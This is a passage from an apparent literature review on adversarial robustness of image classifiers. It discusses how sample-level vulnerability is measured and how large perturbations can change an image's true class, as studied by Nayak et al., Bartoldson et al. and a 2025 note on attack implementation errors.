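In *Holistic Approach to Measure Sample-level Adversarial Vulnerability*, Nayak, Rawal and colleagues (2022) argue that distance to the boundary is an incomplete measure of how hard an image is to attack. For each CIFAR-10 image, they recorded the L2 distance at which an attack on a ResNet-18 succeeded and the number of steps it took. Images at similar distances often needed very different numbers of steps, and distance and step count were only weakly correlated for both DeepFool and PGD. They attribute this to the attack's path, which may be curved, so the number of steps depends on the route as well as the endpoint.

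They conclude that two images at the same distance from the decision boundary can differ in vulnerability. This is reasonable if vulnerability means the attacker's effort, but the minimum adversarial perturbation is defined as a distance, and a harder search doesn't increase it. The disagreement matters for resistant inputs because most experiments stop after a fixed number of steps. An image at an ordinary distance will survive a short attack if the path to the boundary is hard to find, and it will then appear to be far from the boundary.

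Nayak and colleagues propose a second marker, how much the model relies on fine detail. To measure it, they remove the highest-frequency patterns from an image, band by band, until the prediction changes. On an adversarially trained network, they compared cats and cars, the classes most and least vulnerable to PGD. PGD overturned 66% of the network's correct answers on cats and 30% on cars. The network needed an average of 9.4 high-frequency bands to keep its prediction on cats and 1.1 on cars.

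The network was also much less accurate on unattacked images of cats (48.3%) than of cars (92.5%). The comparison covers only two extreme classes, so reliance on fine detail could be a cause of the vulnerability or just another sign that cats are hard for the network to classify.

### When the perturbation changes the true class

A large enough perturbation turns a picture of one thing into a picture of another. A classifier should then change its answer, and one that doesn't is no longer responding to what the picture shows. A test that keeps the original label gives the wrong score here because it counts the unchanged answer as correct.

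Bartoldson and colleagues found that the standard CIFAR-10 budget of 8/255 is large enough for some attacked images to stop fitting their original labels. Their best model misclassified 2,629 of the 10,000 test images under AutoAttack. Three members of the research team and the language model GPT-4 then tried to classify the attacked images. An image counted as valid if at least two of the four gave its original label, or if one person did so with high confidence. By this rule, 727 images no longer fitted their labels. In 39% of those, most of the people chose the same wrong class as the model, because the attack had added what looked like an object of that class. The rest had become ambiguous.

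If people also recognised every image the model got right, their average accuracy under this attack would be 90.5%. Bartoldson and colleagues had separately fitted formulas for how robustness grows with model size, amount of data and data quality, and these also levelled off at about 90%. Leaving out the 727 images raises the model's robust accuracy from 73.7% to 79.5%.

The human test was small, and its three participants all belonged to the team. Some of the images were also doubtful before the attack. The model misclassified about 630 of them unaltered, and the participants got more than a tenth of the unaltered versions wrong. Their accuracy was still about 25% lower on the attacked versions, so the attack caused many of their errors. The figure of 727 is best read as an estimate of how many attacked images don't fit their labels, whether or not the attack is the cause.

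*A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (2025) provides later evidence of the same problem. It concerns a defence that combines predictions made at several image resolutions. An earlier evaluation had found almost no robustness on CIFAR-100, but it used perturbations substantially larger than the stated limit of 8/255. With the limit enforced, accuracy was above 20% in a preliminary test. The successful perturbations also "not infrequently" changed what people saw, for example from a house to a road or from the sea to a mountain. The note supports the finding by Bartoldson and colleagues with examples, but does not count how often such changes occurred.

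A good attack on an ordinary classifier succeeds long before the perturbation changes what the picture shows, but an attack on a very robust classifier has to alter features that people also use. Bartoldson and colleagues cite experiments in which perturbations computed on robust networks fooled people more easily than those computed on ordinary ones.
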